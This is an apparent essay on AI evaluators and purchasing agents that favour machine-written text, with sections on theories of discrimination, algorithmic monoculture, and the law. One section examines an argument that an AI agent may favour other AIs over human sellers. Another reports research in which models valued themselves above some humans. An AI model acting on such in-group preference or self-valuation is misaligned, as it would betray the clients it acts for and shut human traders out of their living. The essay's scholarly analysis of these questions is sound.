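Hellman and other critics doubt that this freedom is separate from subordination, since people usually have to worry about a trait only when society keeps holding it against them. Moreau replies that one bakery among many can restrict a gay couple's freedom while doing little to lower the standing of gay people. Unassisted people are not a subordinate group, so if the critics are right, the bookkeeper cannot rely on this argument either.

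The final way of failing to treat people as equals that Moreau describes is denying them a "basic good", something they need to be full and equal members of their society and to be seen that way by themselves and others. In one of her examples, hospitals in British Columbia did not provide sign-language interpreters. When a deaf couple's twins were born prematurely, the staff communicated with gestures and a note with the word "fine". The Canadian Supreme Court accepted that deaf patients had suffered discrimination.

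If evaluators controlled entry to most jobs, applicants might need a writing model to be considered, just as the parents needed an interpreter. For Moreau, people have access to something only if they can use it with their present resources and abilities, so an expensive subscription would not be enough. A single employer's evaluator would not deny anyone a basic good, because applicants could look elsewhere. Typefaces do not raise the problem as long as every computer comes with a good selection.

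Even widespread screening might not meet the second half of the definition. Moreau imagines scientists who choose to work in the Arctic and find that their water is contaminated. Their lives become harder, but nobody thinks less of them. A famous novelist who refused to use a model would be in a similar position, but employers might see a low-income applicant without one as incompetent. In the supplier case, traders would have a comparable claim if they needed a closed model to earn a living, but a prosperous firm that lost a few orders would not.

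Moreau thinks that feeling excluded does not by itself entitle people to demand a basic good, because they can be mistaken about what they need to be equals. She discusses Canadian fishermen who felt like second-class citizens because the government had reserved some special licences for Indigenous communities. Unassisted applicants would therefore have to show that they could not find work without a model, not merely that they resented having to use one.

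### What each account implies

These explanations can be combined. Moreau presents hers as an alternative to theories with a single explanation, though Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) replies that his own already rests on welfare, priority for the worse off and desert. In *Wrongful Discrimination* (2025), he concludes that harm, disrespect and unequal social relations each explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain some ordinary cases, and that the prospects for any single account are "bleak". An evaluator's preference may therefore be wrong for one of these reasons even if none of the others applies.

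| Account | Applicant case is wrong if | Supplier case is wrong if | Worse than a typeface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit | Style is no guide to ability | Style is no guide to the goods | No |
| Harm | The losers are mostly worse off, or the gate tax is high | The losing traders or their staff are worse off than those who gain | Yes, if it hurts poorer people more or costs more to avoid |
| Disrespect | The deployer knows, or should know, and discounts unassisted applicants' interests | The deployer does the same to human traders | Only because more is at stake |
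| Demeaning message | The practice publicly marks unassisted people as inferior | A powerful buyer publicly treats humans as unfit to trade | Yes, once it has such a meaning |
| Subordination | Unassisted people have low status, or mostly belong to groups that do | Human traders come to rank below the agents' owners | Yes, if it adds to low status |
| Deliberative freedom | Avoiding AI becomes a constant cost that people should not have to bear | Traders must hide that they are human | Yes, because people cannot avoid it as easily |
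| Basic goods | People need a model to find work, cannot get one, and lose standing as equals | Traders need a closed model to earn a living, and lose standing as equals | Yes, because typefaces are free |

The accounts also imply different remedies. Giving every applicant a good writing model would remove most of the gate tax and meet the demand for access. It would not help someone who refuses to use one on principle, and a better candidate who wrote her own letter could still lose to a weaker one who used a model. Removing the evaluator's preference for machine-written text would solve those two problems as well.

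## How the harm compares with discrimination between people

A bookkeeper who applies without AI help could face about as large a disadvantage as an applicant with a Middle Eastern-sounding name. In Carlsson and Rooth's first Swedish experiment, applications with Swedish-sounding names received 1.5 times as many callbacks as equally good ones with Middle Eastern-sounding names. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, machine-assisted applicants were up to 1.6 times as likely to be shortlisted as unassisted ones. The gap would probably be smaller in real hiring, because employers usually see more than a summary. Even if the gaps were equal, losing a job over writing style could be a lesser harm than losing it over one's origin, though in a few respects it could be a greater one.

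### History and stigma

The bias towards machine prose is milder than discrimination by race or sex in that it has no long history of exclusion behind it. For generations, laws and customs kept people out of schools, professions and property because of their race or sex, and their descendants often still have less money and fewer useful contacts. A rejection today adds to that disadvantage. No law ever barred people from work for writing their own letters, and until a few years ago nearly everyone did so.

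This harm also carries less stigma. An employer who turns Ali Hassan down for his name may think less of him, and others may share that view. At present, readers are more likely to look down on machine writing than on human writing. AI-written admissions essays were at a disadvantage, and people chose literary passages less often when they were labelled as AI-written. A person might admire a letter that the AI evaluator marked down. That does little to help the bookkeeper if no person ever reads her letter, but the rejection does not lower her standing with anybody.

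Both points depend on what the evaluators penalise. If they mostly penalise signs of class, dialect or nationality, the people who lose out already live with the history and the stigma, and the evaluators make their position worse.

### The gate tax

The biggest difference is that the bookkeeper can easily avoid the harm by having a model rewrite her letter, which takes a minute. Ali Hassan could have applied as Erik Karlsson, but he would have had to hide his name until the interview and then explain the lie.

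The gate tax is the burden on people who use a model to avoid being marked down. Laurito and colleagues expect it in what they call the conservative scenario, where models remain assistants. People need money for a model, and they also need to know which one to use and how to use it well. Society loses too, because the spending improves nothing. If a hundred applicants for one post each pay $20 for a month's subscription, they spend $2,000 in total. The evaluator has no unassisted letters to mark down, and the employer still hires one person.

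Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work, is one example of what access to an AI writing tool can cost. In April 2023 it launched a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter at one click, open only to members who paid at least $8.95 a month. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that nearly two-thirds of workers with access used it at least once. They estimated that access raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, but this result did not hold up in all their checks. The employers were people, so any gain did not come from AI–AI bias.

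In the speculative scenario, where AI agents trade as independent parties, nobody will sell the owner of the textile firm access to the best writing models, so he cannot pay the gate tax.

Laurito and colleagues concede that similar divisions could arise in both scenarios without any bias. A hotel chain might prefer AI agents because they answer at night, and an applicant who uses AI might send out five times as many letters. Only losses beyond those caused by such advantages count as harm from the bias.

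### "Anyone can use a model"

One could reply that anyone can avoid this bias by using a model. This is a strong reply in the applicant's case, because a month's subscription costs very little compared with a bookkeeper's salary. Similarly, few people would think it unjust for an employer to insist on typed letters in a town where the library had computers.

Paying for a chatbot may not protect an applicant, however. Pagan and colleagues, whose evaluators marked down letters from small free models, go too far in inferring that applicants without a paid subscription have only such models to use, since several commercial chatbots also have free versions. But a newer model did not reliably help either. Evaluators given only the letter scored GPT-4o-mini's letters well above those of its successor, GPT-5-mini. When evaluators were also given the CV, GPT-5-mini tied for first and GPT-4o-mini fell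 slightly below average. An applicant cannot know which result applies to the employer she is writing to.

Applicants who use a model also give up writing in their own words. For most people a cover letter is a chore, and they lose little by sending someone else's sentences. People who object to AI on principle or take pride in their writing lose more, and the pressure on them to use a model grows as others give in. Xu and colleagues warn of a "lock-in" effect, in which the dominant models' style spreads among applicants and so strengthens its own advantage.

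Most people would find it insulting to tell Ali Hassan that he can always call himself Erik, because the advice asks the victim to adapt and does nothing to correct the employer's fault. Telling the bookkeeper to use a model asks much less of her, but it has the same defect. The advice is no help to the human trader in the speculative scenario, since he cannot get the model.

### Correcting the evaluator or widening access

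Yu asks whether the remedy is to correct the bias or to give people better access to AI help. Better access is a serious option because it is cheap and many people would welcome it. By contrast, nobody would propose dealing with the Swedish employers by helping applicants to change their names.

Employers learn very little from a cover letter that anyone can produce without effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied workers bidding for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, tailoring a letter more closely to the job by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted success.

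Galdin and Silbert estimated the wider effect by simulating a market in which letters carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. The 19% figure comes from this simulation, although Pagan and colleagues cite it as an observed effect.

Cui and colleagues found that, among employers on the same site, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the writing tool launched. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so careful unassisted writers lost much of the benefit of tailoring even though no biased model was involved. Overall hiring and wages showed no clear change.

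If employers stop giving weight to letters, a preference for machine-written ones can do little harm, and most of the gate tax disappears too. But the employers on Freelancer.com were people, and the change appeared within a month. An AI evaluator may well keep rewarding style until somebody changes it.

Correction is therefore the better remedy where the preference serves no purpose. It helps people who cannot or will not use a model, and the measures that Xu and colleagues tried suggest that an employer can achieve much of it cheaply. Yu has a stronger point where the preference follows something useful. An evaluator that rewards letters for covering the duties in the advertisement may be working as intended. The employer could address that part of the gap by telling every applicant to cover those duties, which they could do without a model.

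### Who can see the bias

Ali Hassan never learns why a particular employer didn't call, but he may well suspect the reason. The unassisted bookkeeper has no cause to suspect the evaluator, so she is more likely to conclude that she isn't qualified enough, and she might pay for a course she does not need.

Like the rejected applicant, the employer is unlikely to notice the bias. Pagan and colleagues point out that demographic bias shows up in the records of who got through, but a preference for certain writing models does not, because employers don't know which tool each applicant used. To find it, someone has to test the evaluator with different letters for the same candidate. A weak candidate who got through on a good letter will probably fail at interview, so employers are more likely to notice that mistake than the rejection of a strong candidate they never meet.

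The victims of this bias are less likely to detect it than victims of racism are, but an investigator can prove it more easily. An employer who reads the same application twice under different names will remember the first reading. An evaluator can run the same test on an AI system a thousand times in an afternoon, because the system can start each reading with no memory of the others.

### The same verdict from every employer

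The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces does not wrong the other applicants merely by being arbitrary, since an employer has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. The damage one such employer does is also limited. But when many employers use the same algorithm with the same pointless rule, which Creel and Hellman call an "algorithmic leviathan", people with ordinary shoelaces lose access to a large part of the job market. They argue that exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which a pointless rule lacks, even if the excluded people do not form a salient group.

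An example shows how much the scale matters. Suppose an unassisted applicant has a 0.20 chance of reaching any one shortlist, and an equally qualified assisted applicant has a chance of 0.32, which is 60% higher. Each applies for ten jobs. If the employers decide independently, the chance of at least one success is

Unassisted: 1 − (1 − 0.20)¹⁰ = 0.89

Assisted: 1 − (1 − 0.32)¹⁰ = 0.98

If every employer's model gives the same result, making ten applications gives no better chance of being shortlisted than making one, and the chances stay at 0.20 and 0.32. The unassisted applicant gets two shortlistings on average (10 × 0.20), whether the employers' results are identical or independent. With independent results, most such applicants get between one and three, whereas with identical results one in five gets all ten and the rest get none.

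People normally have some protection from prejudice because employers differ. Even in Carlsson and Rooth's follow-up experiment, 41 employers invited only the man with the Middle Eastern name.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when many employers use the same supplier's hiring algorithms. They obtained records of about four million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and algorithms from the company pymetrics turned the results into recommendations. The algorithms were not language models, but these records are the best evidence on repeated rejection in real hiring.

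The algorithms rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If their decisions had been independent, roughly 3% of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected for all of them (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). The actual figure was 10%, and 4% of people who applied for ten positions were rejected for all ten. Bommasani and colleagues then ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the algorithms, and even the least successful applicant passed 52. But an applicant had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below one in a thousand, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

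Some of this clustering may be deserved, since a weak applicant will tend to fail everywhere even if employers judge separately. Bommasani and colleagues compare it with an earlier experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, in which rejections clustered no more than chance predicts. But that experiment used equally appealing applications, so it had no weak applicants to fail everywhere. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much of the clustering comes from sharing a supplier.

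Language models from different developers differ, but their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) had proposed that systems sharing training data or an underlying model would reject more of the same people. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in language models to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring.

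This limits Creel and Hellman's remedy. They suggest that employers choose at random among several equally accurate algorithms, so that a good applicant misjudged by one has a chance with another. That works for errors that the algorithms don't share. But all five evaluators in the product experiment favoured machine-written descriptions, so choosing among them at random would have helped the human sellers very little.

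### Does a shared verdict put more people out of work?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that when firms share an algorithm, rejection by one need not mean rejection by all. Suppose two firms each hire one person and both rank the candidates A, B, C. The first hires A, so the second hires B, whom the first rejected. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. In the ten-application example, the few applicants who reach every shortlist can take only one job each, so employers have to look further down their lists.

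The figures of 20% and 32% therefore describe a first round of shortlists, not final employment. But the argument does not establish who will end up without a job. If 100 equally qualified bookkeepers, half of whom apply without AI help, compete for 90 jobs, ten will be out of work under any system. If the employers' models always favour machine-written applications, all ten will be people who applied without AI help, whether the employers share one model or use ninety models with the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan accept that varied algorithms may protect groups when each algorithm is strongly biased against some group or other. That protection depends on the algorithms disfavouring different groups.

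A preference for machine prose may be worse than an individual employer's racism, most clearly because it reaches further. It is not worse in this respect than racism in an evaluator that many employers share, which reaches just as far. In the pymetrics data, Black applicants passed at markedly lower rates than the most successful group in 10.6% of positions, although the rates pooled across positions looked fairly close (52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white ones). Hedden and Raghavan see one advantage in sharing an algorithm, since a bias in a single algorithm may be easier to find and remove than one spread over many.

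### Whether competition will remove the bias

Becker's argument that competition wears down employers' biases gives some hope here too, and it applies best to the supplier case. Suppose a purchasing agent favours machine-written offers so much that it treats a human trader's price as if it were 5% higher. To beat an AI agent asking $10 for a towel, the human trader then has to ask less than $9.52 ($10 ÷ 1.05). A hotel chain that pays $10 when it could have paid $9.60 wastes $40,000 on every 100,000 towels, and a rival with an unbiased purchasing agent can undercut it.

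Competition does less to correct this bias in hiring. When two bookkeepers are equally good and would earn the same wage, an employer loses nothing by choosing between them on style, so a rival gains nothing by choosing differently. The employer loses only if style leads it to hire a weaker candidate over a stronger one, and it rarely finds out because it never sees the stronger candidate work. Rejected applicants with rent to pay also cannot keep searching until they find a firm whose evaluator lacks this preference, and there may be no such firm if evaluators share it.

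Competition can even keep firms using a shared tool when they would do better as a group without it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models two firms that each hire one person, using either their own judgement or a more accurate shared algorithm. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. Yet they would hire better people on average if both used their own judgement, because two independent opinions contain more information than one opinion used twice.

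The best evidence that markets can correct themselves comes from Freelancer.com. Cui and colleagues found that experienced employers, more than inexperienced ones, gave less weight to tailored letters than before, perhaps because they knew the applicants better. But employers then relied more on workers' records on the site, and the correlation between callbacks and reputation scores rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues note that this may favour established workers over newcomers.

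### Losses that build up

A worker who misses her first job on such a site has no record to show when she applies for the second. Racial discrimination builds up in a similar way over a lifetime. A child at a poor school gets a worse job, can afford only a poor neighbourhood, and later sends their own children to the same school. Laurito and colleagues expect the losses from a lasting bias against humans to accumulate too.

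The bookkeeper can break the chain more easily. She was not born unassisted, her children do not inherit the condition, and she can use a model for her next application. But that will not recover the jobs she has already missed. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that long unemployment damages people's finances and health, and add that repeated rejection may lead some people to stop looking for work.

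Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm would leave the same people without work year after year, since any decent one would respond to new qualifications and recent job performance. This offers little reassurance to someone who has never had a job, because she has no job performance to show.

In the supplier case, the losses continue for as long as the best models stay closed to outsiders. If lost orders cut the textile firm's growth from 5% a year to 3%, then after twenty years the owner's children would inherit a firm about a third smaller than it could have been (1.03²⁰ ÷ 1.05²⁰ ≈ 0.68).

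## Whether an AI may favour its own kind

Suppose the hotel chain's purchasing agent rejected the textile firm's offer and recorded its reason as "the other seller is an AI". Most people would object. Yet most people would also rescue a stranger from a burning building before a dog, and would explain that the stranger is human. A defender of the agent could build an argument on that explanation:

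1. Humans may favour humans simply because they are human.
2. If belonging to the same kind permits humans to favour each other, it permits members of any other kind to do so too.
3. So an AI may favour AIs simply because they are AIs.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say that human partiality is a prejudice too, or find a relevant difference between humans and AIs.

The argument is a defence of favouring one's own kind, a motive that current evaluators mostly seem to lack, since they respond more to a text's style than to who wrote it. It also applies only to the supplier case, because all the candidates in the applicant and tool cases are human. It would matter most if purchasing agents began sorting sellers into humans and machines.

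### Is favouring humans a prejudice?

The philosopher Peter Singer (1986), in *All Animals Are Equal*, argues that favouring one's own species is a form of discrimination, like racism. He holds that we should give equal weight to the similar interests of every being an action affects. This doesn't require treating everyone alike, since a pig has no interest in voting. A racist violates the principle by giving extra weight to the interests of his own race, and a "speciesist" does so by letting the interests of his own species override the greater interests of others. Singer argues that a scientist shows a bias in favour of humans if he experiments on an ape but would not do the same to an orphaned human infant who was no more aware of what was happening.

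On Singer's view, an AI that favoured AIs would make the same mistake as a human who favours humans. The symmetry argument would then not excuse the purchasing agent, but it would mean that most people also have a prejudice to correct.

Shelly Kagan challenged Singer in *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016). Jaquet's similarly titled reply, *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, presents the challenge as a dilemma about the phrase "like interests" in Singer's principle. If the phrase means interests that matter equally to the well-being of those who have them, the principle seems false, because an innocent prisoner's misery seems to count for more than the equal misery of a man who deserves his sentence. If it means interests that are alike in every morally relevant way, Singer has to assume that species is morally irrelevant, which is what he set out to prove.

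Singer chose the first meaning, and answered that punishment is justified because it deters crime. Jaquet thinks this misses the point, which is how much deserved suffering matters, not whether to punish. He adds that nearly everyone thinks parents should give extra weight to their own children's interests. Singer could reply that a child's interests matter more to her parents but not more *absolutely*. But that reply would also allow what Jaquet calls "indexical speciesism", the view that humans have no higher status than other animals but owe each other special concern as members of one species. The symmetry argument extends this kind of partiality to machines.

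Jaquet still thinks speciesism is wrong, but for a different reason. He thinks species is merely biological, like skin colour and sex. It implies nothing about a being's mind, so we should not weigh equal interests differently because of it. This reasoning extends naturally to machines. If an AI had a mind just like a person's, running on silicon would be as irrelevant as skin colour, whether a human or another AI was choosing.

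### Williams's defence

The best-known defence of favouring humans is Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice*. Williams argues that favouring humans reflects the unsurprising fact that they matter more *to us*. He denies that this implies they matter more to the universe, which he thinks has no point of view.

Williams also sees a difference between favouring humans and racism. Few racists thought "he's black" was a sufficient reason by itself, so when they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character. But "it's a human being" does work as a reason by itself, and people don't usually try to support it with another. Williams accepts that this difference does not prove that favouring humans is innocent. The philosopher Julian Savulescu objects that racists could also have cited race without further justification. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*,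 replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they might have worked.

To show what kind of reason it is, Williams imagines the arrival of benevolent aliens who are better than humans at running peaceful societies. They propose to remove, painlessly, whatever human peculiarities get in the way. Some people would collaborate, while others would resist under a slogan such as "Stand up for human beings". Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, much as a small nation might appeal to loyalty to its culture. He thinks we already rely on this loyalty but rarely notice, because no other creature on earth can appeal to a loyalty of its own.

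An AI agent might one day be such a creature, so Williams's defence seems to support the symmetry argument. But that support is limited, because if there is no neutral point of view, an AI's loyalties give humans no reason to let it act on them. Williams quotes the philosopher Max Stirner, who said that the tiger attacking him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down. Human traders could similarly accept that an AI had its own loyalties and still campaign to ban it from acting on them.

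Williams ends by asking his opponents which side they are on. Singer answers, in a line Grau quotes, "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer thinks we should reject the instinct to back our own species, just as we should reject the instinct to back our own tribe.

Loyalty also has limits, even for those who accept it as a reason for favouritism. A father may spend more on his own daughter than on a stranger's child, but he may not injure the stranger's child to help her. An AI agent that places a single order with another AI agent instead of a human trader only withholds a benefit from the trader. If AI agents controlled a whole market and bought only from each other, they could deprive him of his living, which would be much harder to excuse as loyalty.

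### Favouring persons instead of humans

Kagan doubts that most people favour humans as such. According to *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a report of one of his lectures, he points out that nobody thinks Superman matters less for belonging to another species. He thinks people instead value being a person, which to him means being self-conscious and at least minimally rational.

If Kagan is right, the symmetry argument rests on a mistake about human partiality. An AI that was a person would deserve the same consideration as a human, and neither could claim extra for its kind. Otherwise, the AI would count for less than the human trader, and a purchasing agent would be wrong to favour it.

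Some humans, such as those with very severe brain damage from birth, are not persons in this sense. Kagan suggests that they still have a higher status than animals with similar minds because they could have been persons, a view he calls "modal personism". DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, replies that a football team gets no points for a kick that could have gone in. McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, argues that the potential to become a person should count at least as much as lost potential. If scientists could insert genes that gradually turned a dog into a person, ordinary dogs might then have this higher status too.

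The same difficulty would arise with software. If a developer could gradually upgrade a purchasing agent until it became a person, then perhaps today's agent already has the potential to become one. That seems a strange reason to give it a higher status now, which counts against basing status on potential.

### What an AI's own kind would be

The agent in the opening example favoured "an AI", but its own kind could be narrower, such as copies of the same model or models from the same developer. Żatuchin found that the two OpenAI models in the product experiment did not favour each other's texts, so having the same developer does not reliably produce partiality. This finding does not settle whether having the same developer could justify partiality.

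Jaquet argues that parents' special duties come from raising a child, taking responsibility for it and forming a bond with it. It would be wrong to favour a biological child over an adopted one merely because of the genetic tie. Two models that share an architecture or training data have something like a genetic tie. By the same reasoning, that tie does not justify them in favouring each other, and they would need something like a shared life.

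Savulescu imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks people would hardly care, and infers that species does not matter. Grau answers that we would still call the silicon half human, because the everyday idea of a human being does not depend on chemistry. If Grau is right, an AI that had lived among people for decades might have more in common with them than with an AI purchasing agent it had never met.

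AI agents could also develop relationships with each other. Two that had traded honestly for ten years might have reason to trust each other, but a human trader with the same record would have earned the same trust. Their history is therefore a reason to favour reliable partners rather than machines.

Loyalty also seems to require a point of view, since someone who is loyal to a group cares what happens to its other members. Whether a model has attitudes is disputed. If it has none, it may still produce the sentence "we AIs should stick together", but the sentence would not express anyone's loyalty. The symmetry argument would then fail, because only humans could be loyal to their own kind.

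### Whether the favoured AI can benefit

A father's partiality makes sense because his daughter gains from it. Singer says that a stone has no interest in not being kicked along the road, because it cannot suffer and nothing we do affects its welfare. If AI agents are like stones in this respect, favouring them does them no good. The human trader loses an order, and only the other agent's owners gain.

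Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have interests. Kagan thinks that a plant has an interest in water. DeGrazia doubts this, and distinguishes harm from damage, so that a car can be damaged but not harmed. If a plant has an interest in water because water helps it function, a car seems to have an equal interest in oil. An AI agent built to win orders has a function in the same sense. If having a function is not enough, the agent would need feelings, or perhaps goals of its own, before winning orders could be good for it.

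Nobody has settled whether any AI system meets either condition. The table shows what each of the three positions would imply under three possible answers, although Singer, Kagan and Williams were mostly writing about animals.

| If AI agents | Singer | Kagan | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| cannot be benefited or harmed | There are no AI interests to weigh against the trader's | The trader is a person and the agents are not, so he comes first | Humans may favour humans, and the agents have no side to take |
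| have feelings but are not persons | Equal interests count equally, so neither humans nor AIs may favour their own | Agents count, but persons count more | Humans may favour humans, but should extend some sympathy to the agents |
| are persons | Neither may favour their own | Neither may favour their own | Each may have its own loyalty, and they must work out how to live together |

Only Williams's position could allow an AI to favour AIs because they are AIs, and only if it can have a loyalty of its own. Even then, a sale might not benefit the selling agent, since the payment for the towels goes to the agent's owner and a conscious agent might prefer fewer orders.

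### Acting for a client

A hotel's purchasing officer may buy towels for her own bathroom from her cousin, even if they cost a little more. Her loyalty to her family is proper, but she may not spend the hotel's money this way, because the hotel pays her to find good towels at a good price.

An AI purchasing agent should be compared with an employee. The symmetry argument instead compares it with a private person making a private choice. Even if AIs were persons with a shared life and a legitimate loyalty to each other, an agent spending a client's money would have no more right to act on that loyalty than an employee has to act on her own loyalties at work.

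Suppose a hotel's buyer receives two equally good offers, one of them from her cousin. Choosing her cousin costs the hotel nothing, but it is unfair to the other trader, who expected her to judge his offer on its merits. The hotel also has no easy way to check that the offers were equal. The buyer, or an AI agent in her place, could avoid both problems by tossing a coin.

A client such as a hotel might tell its AI agent to buy from local family firms, or only from humans, and the agent would then be carrying out the hotel's preference. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the hotel may favour those suppliers, not on whether its agent is a human or an AI. A purchasing officer may also refuse on grounds of conscience to deal with a factory that mistreats its workers, provided she tells her employer. If AI agents could suffer, an AI might similarly object to a supplier that mistreated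 AI agents, but a human officer could make the same objection, so it would not depend on being an AI.

The argument that an AI may favour its own kind is strongest for an AI that trades on its own account, as in the more speculative scenario Laurito and colleagues describe, because it has no client to betray. But a shopkeeper who spends only his own money may favour his friends and still should not refuse to deal with people of another race. An independent AI would likewise have to show that favouring other AIs is more like favouring friends than like racial discrimination.

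### Do people favour humans over AI agents?

In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (2025), Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues tested how people treat an AI agent that disagrees with them. They showed 500 people in the United States clouds of dots for a second and a half each. Participants guessed whether each cloud had more or fewer dots than a stated number, which was in fact always the exact number of dots. Participants then divided points between two possibilities, that another party had made the same guess as they had or that it had made the opposite guess. Half the participants believed the other party was a person, and half believed it was an AI agent. The points would supposedly become money for that party, but never for the participant.

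The researchers scored the choices from −12 to 12, where zero means agreement made no difference and a positive score means participants rewarded it. They had preregistered a prediction that people would discriminate more against an AI agent that disagreed with them than against a person who did. Participants rewarded agreement in both groups, and the average scores for the AI agent were 3.5, 1.3 and 3.0 on the three measures. But the estimated difference between the AI and human groups was only 0.05 points (95% interval −0.52 to 0.61). Participants' trust in AI and familiarity with it did not predict their scores.

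This is good evidence that people punish disagreement about equally in humans and AI agents, at least over something as trivial as dots, but weaker evidence that they have no preference for humans. The scores measure how much agreement mattered, so they might not show whether people were less generous to AI agents overall. No participant had to choose between a person and an AI, as the purchasing agent does. Zhuang and colleagues also did not make clear what an AI would do with money, and 32 participants doubted the story.

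Wang and colleagues' AI agents did not favour their own group over humans either. Neither experiment showed the loyalty to one's own kind that the symmetry argument relies on, though both used artificial tasks with nothing at stake.

### How models weigh lives

Models express preferences between kinds of being when researchers ask them directly. In *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 1,009 statements that reflect a bias against animals, such as a remark about how soft a pigskin jacket is. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 37% as morally wrong.

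On a questionnaire measuring the belief that animals matter less than humans, people averaged 3.6 out of 7 and the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. But in dilemmas about a sinking boat, the models favoured humans more strongly than people did, and nearly always saved one human over as many as a hundred dogs or pigs.

In a third test, the models had to choose between a human and a chimpanzee who both needed treatment for a disease. When the two had equal mental abilities, all eight models chose the midpoint of the scale, favouring neither. When the chimpanzee had greater abilities, six models favoured the chimpanzee and two chose the midpoint. People favoured the human every time. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively conclude that models may save humans in the boat because they assume humans have greater mental abilities. They warn that the wording drew attention to those abilities, and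 that models might give weight to an irrelevant trait if the wording emphasised it.

None of these dilemmas included an AI. If models do rank lives by mental ability, they might favour a very capable AI over a person, but not because it was also an AI. The boat results show that a model can favour a kind it does not belong to, probably because it learned to do so from human writing. A model that favoured AIs might likewise be repeating what people have written about them.

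Mazeika and colleagues compared AIs and people more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had models choose between pairs of outcomes, used the choices to calculate how much each model valued each outcome, and derived "exchange rates" from those values. For example, if a model were indifferent between a benefit to one AI and the same benefit to three people, the rate would be one to three. The researchers report cases in which models valued themselves above some humans, and argue that models have coherent values that go beyond repeating biases in their training data.

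Coherence is evidence that the choices are not random, but it does not show that the exchange rates would guide a model's actions. A model that must pick one of two outcomes cannot rate them as equally good. In the chimpanzee dilemmas, where models could choose a midpoint, all eight did so when abilities were equal. Without that option, some of them might have seemed to prefer one species. The questionnaire and the boat dilemmas also suggest opposite conclusions about the same bias, so an exchange rate based on one type of question may not hold for another. Asking a model to weigh an AI's well-being against a person's also assumes that the AI has well-being.

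The exchange rates are still a reason to test purchasing agents. A useful test would be to give an agent two identical offers, label one as coming from a human and the other from an AI, then swap the labels and count the orders for each label. The style of the offers could not explain a consistent preference for the AI seller.

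## Direct discrimination and the protected grounds in law

If an AI purchasing agent openly refused to buy from humans, the owner of the textile firm would have the clearest possible complaint of discrimination against humans, but he would almost certainly still lose in court. A claim of direct discrimination, or "disparate treatment" in US law, can succeed only if the worse treatment happened in an area that discrimination law regulates and was because of a protected ground. None of the main American, EU or British statutes lists being human, or writing without an AI model, as a protected ground.

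### What the main statutes cover

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination at work. In the EU, Council Directive 2000/43/EC covers race, Council Directive 2000/78/EC covers four other grounds, and separate rules cover sex. Member states must write these directives into national law. Britain has brought its rules together in the *Equality Act 2010*.

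| Law | Protected grounds | Main areas covered |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Employment |
| Directive 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | Employment, self-employment, education, social protection, goods and services |
| Directive 2000/78 | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Employment, self-employment, vocational training |
| Equality Act 2010 | Race, sex, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, age, disability, religion or belief, pregnancy or maternity, being married or in a civil partnership | Work, services, premises, education, associations |

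The unassisted bookkeeper's complaint is about hiring, which these laws regulate. Both directives cover selection criteria and recruitment conditions at public and private employers. Title VII also covers hiring, but only by employers with at least fifteen employees, so it might not apply to a small accountancy firm.

The supplier case is harder to fit into these laws. Title VII protects employees and job applicants, and a trader offering towels is neither. Directive 2000/78 covers access to self-employment, and in *J.K. v TP* (2023) the EU Court of Justice applied it to a freelance video editor who had lost his work for a broadcaster. But the Court distinguished such personal work from merely supplying goods. Directive 2000/43 covers the supply of goods and services to the public, which most naturally protects customers, such as a guest whom the hotel turns away. It also encourages member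 states to protect companies that suffer because of their members' racial or ethnic origin. That might help the textile firm if the agent had rejected it because its owners were Kurdish, but not if the agent had rejected it because they were human.

### The elements of a claim

Braeutigam (2025), in *Key concepts*, a training presentation for judges, divides the directives' definition of direct discrimination into three elements. Someone must treat a person less favourably than they treat, have treated or would treat another, in a comparable situation, and on a protected ground. The three cases do not fail at the same points:

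| Element | Supplier case | Applicant case | Tool case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less favourable treatment | Yes, the trader loses the order | Yes, the unassisted applicant ranks lower | Yes, the user of the less favoured model ranks lower |
| Comparable situation | Doubtful, because the rival is an AI agent | Yes, the rival is an equally qualified person | Yes, the rival is an equally qualified person |
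| Protected ground | No | No | No |

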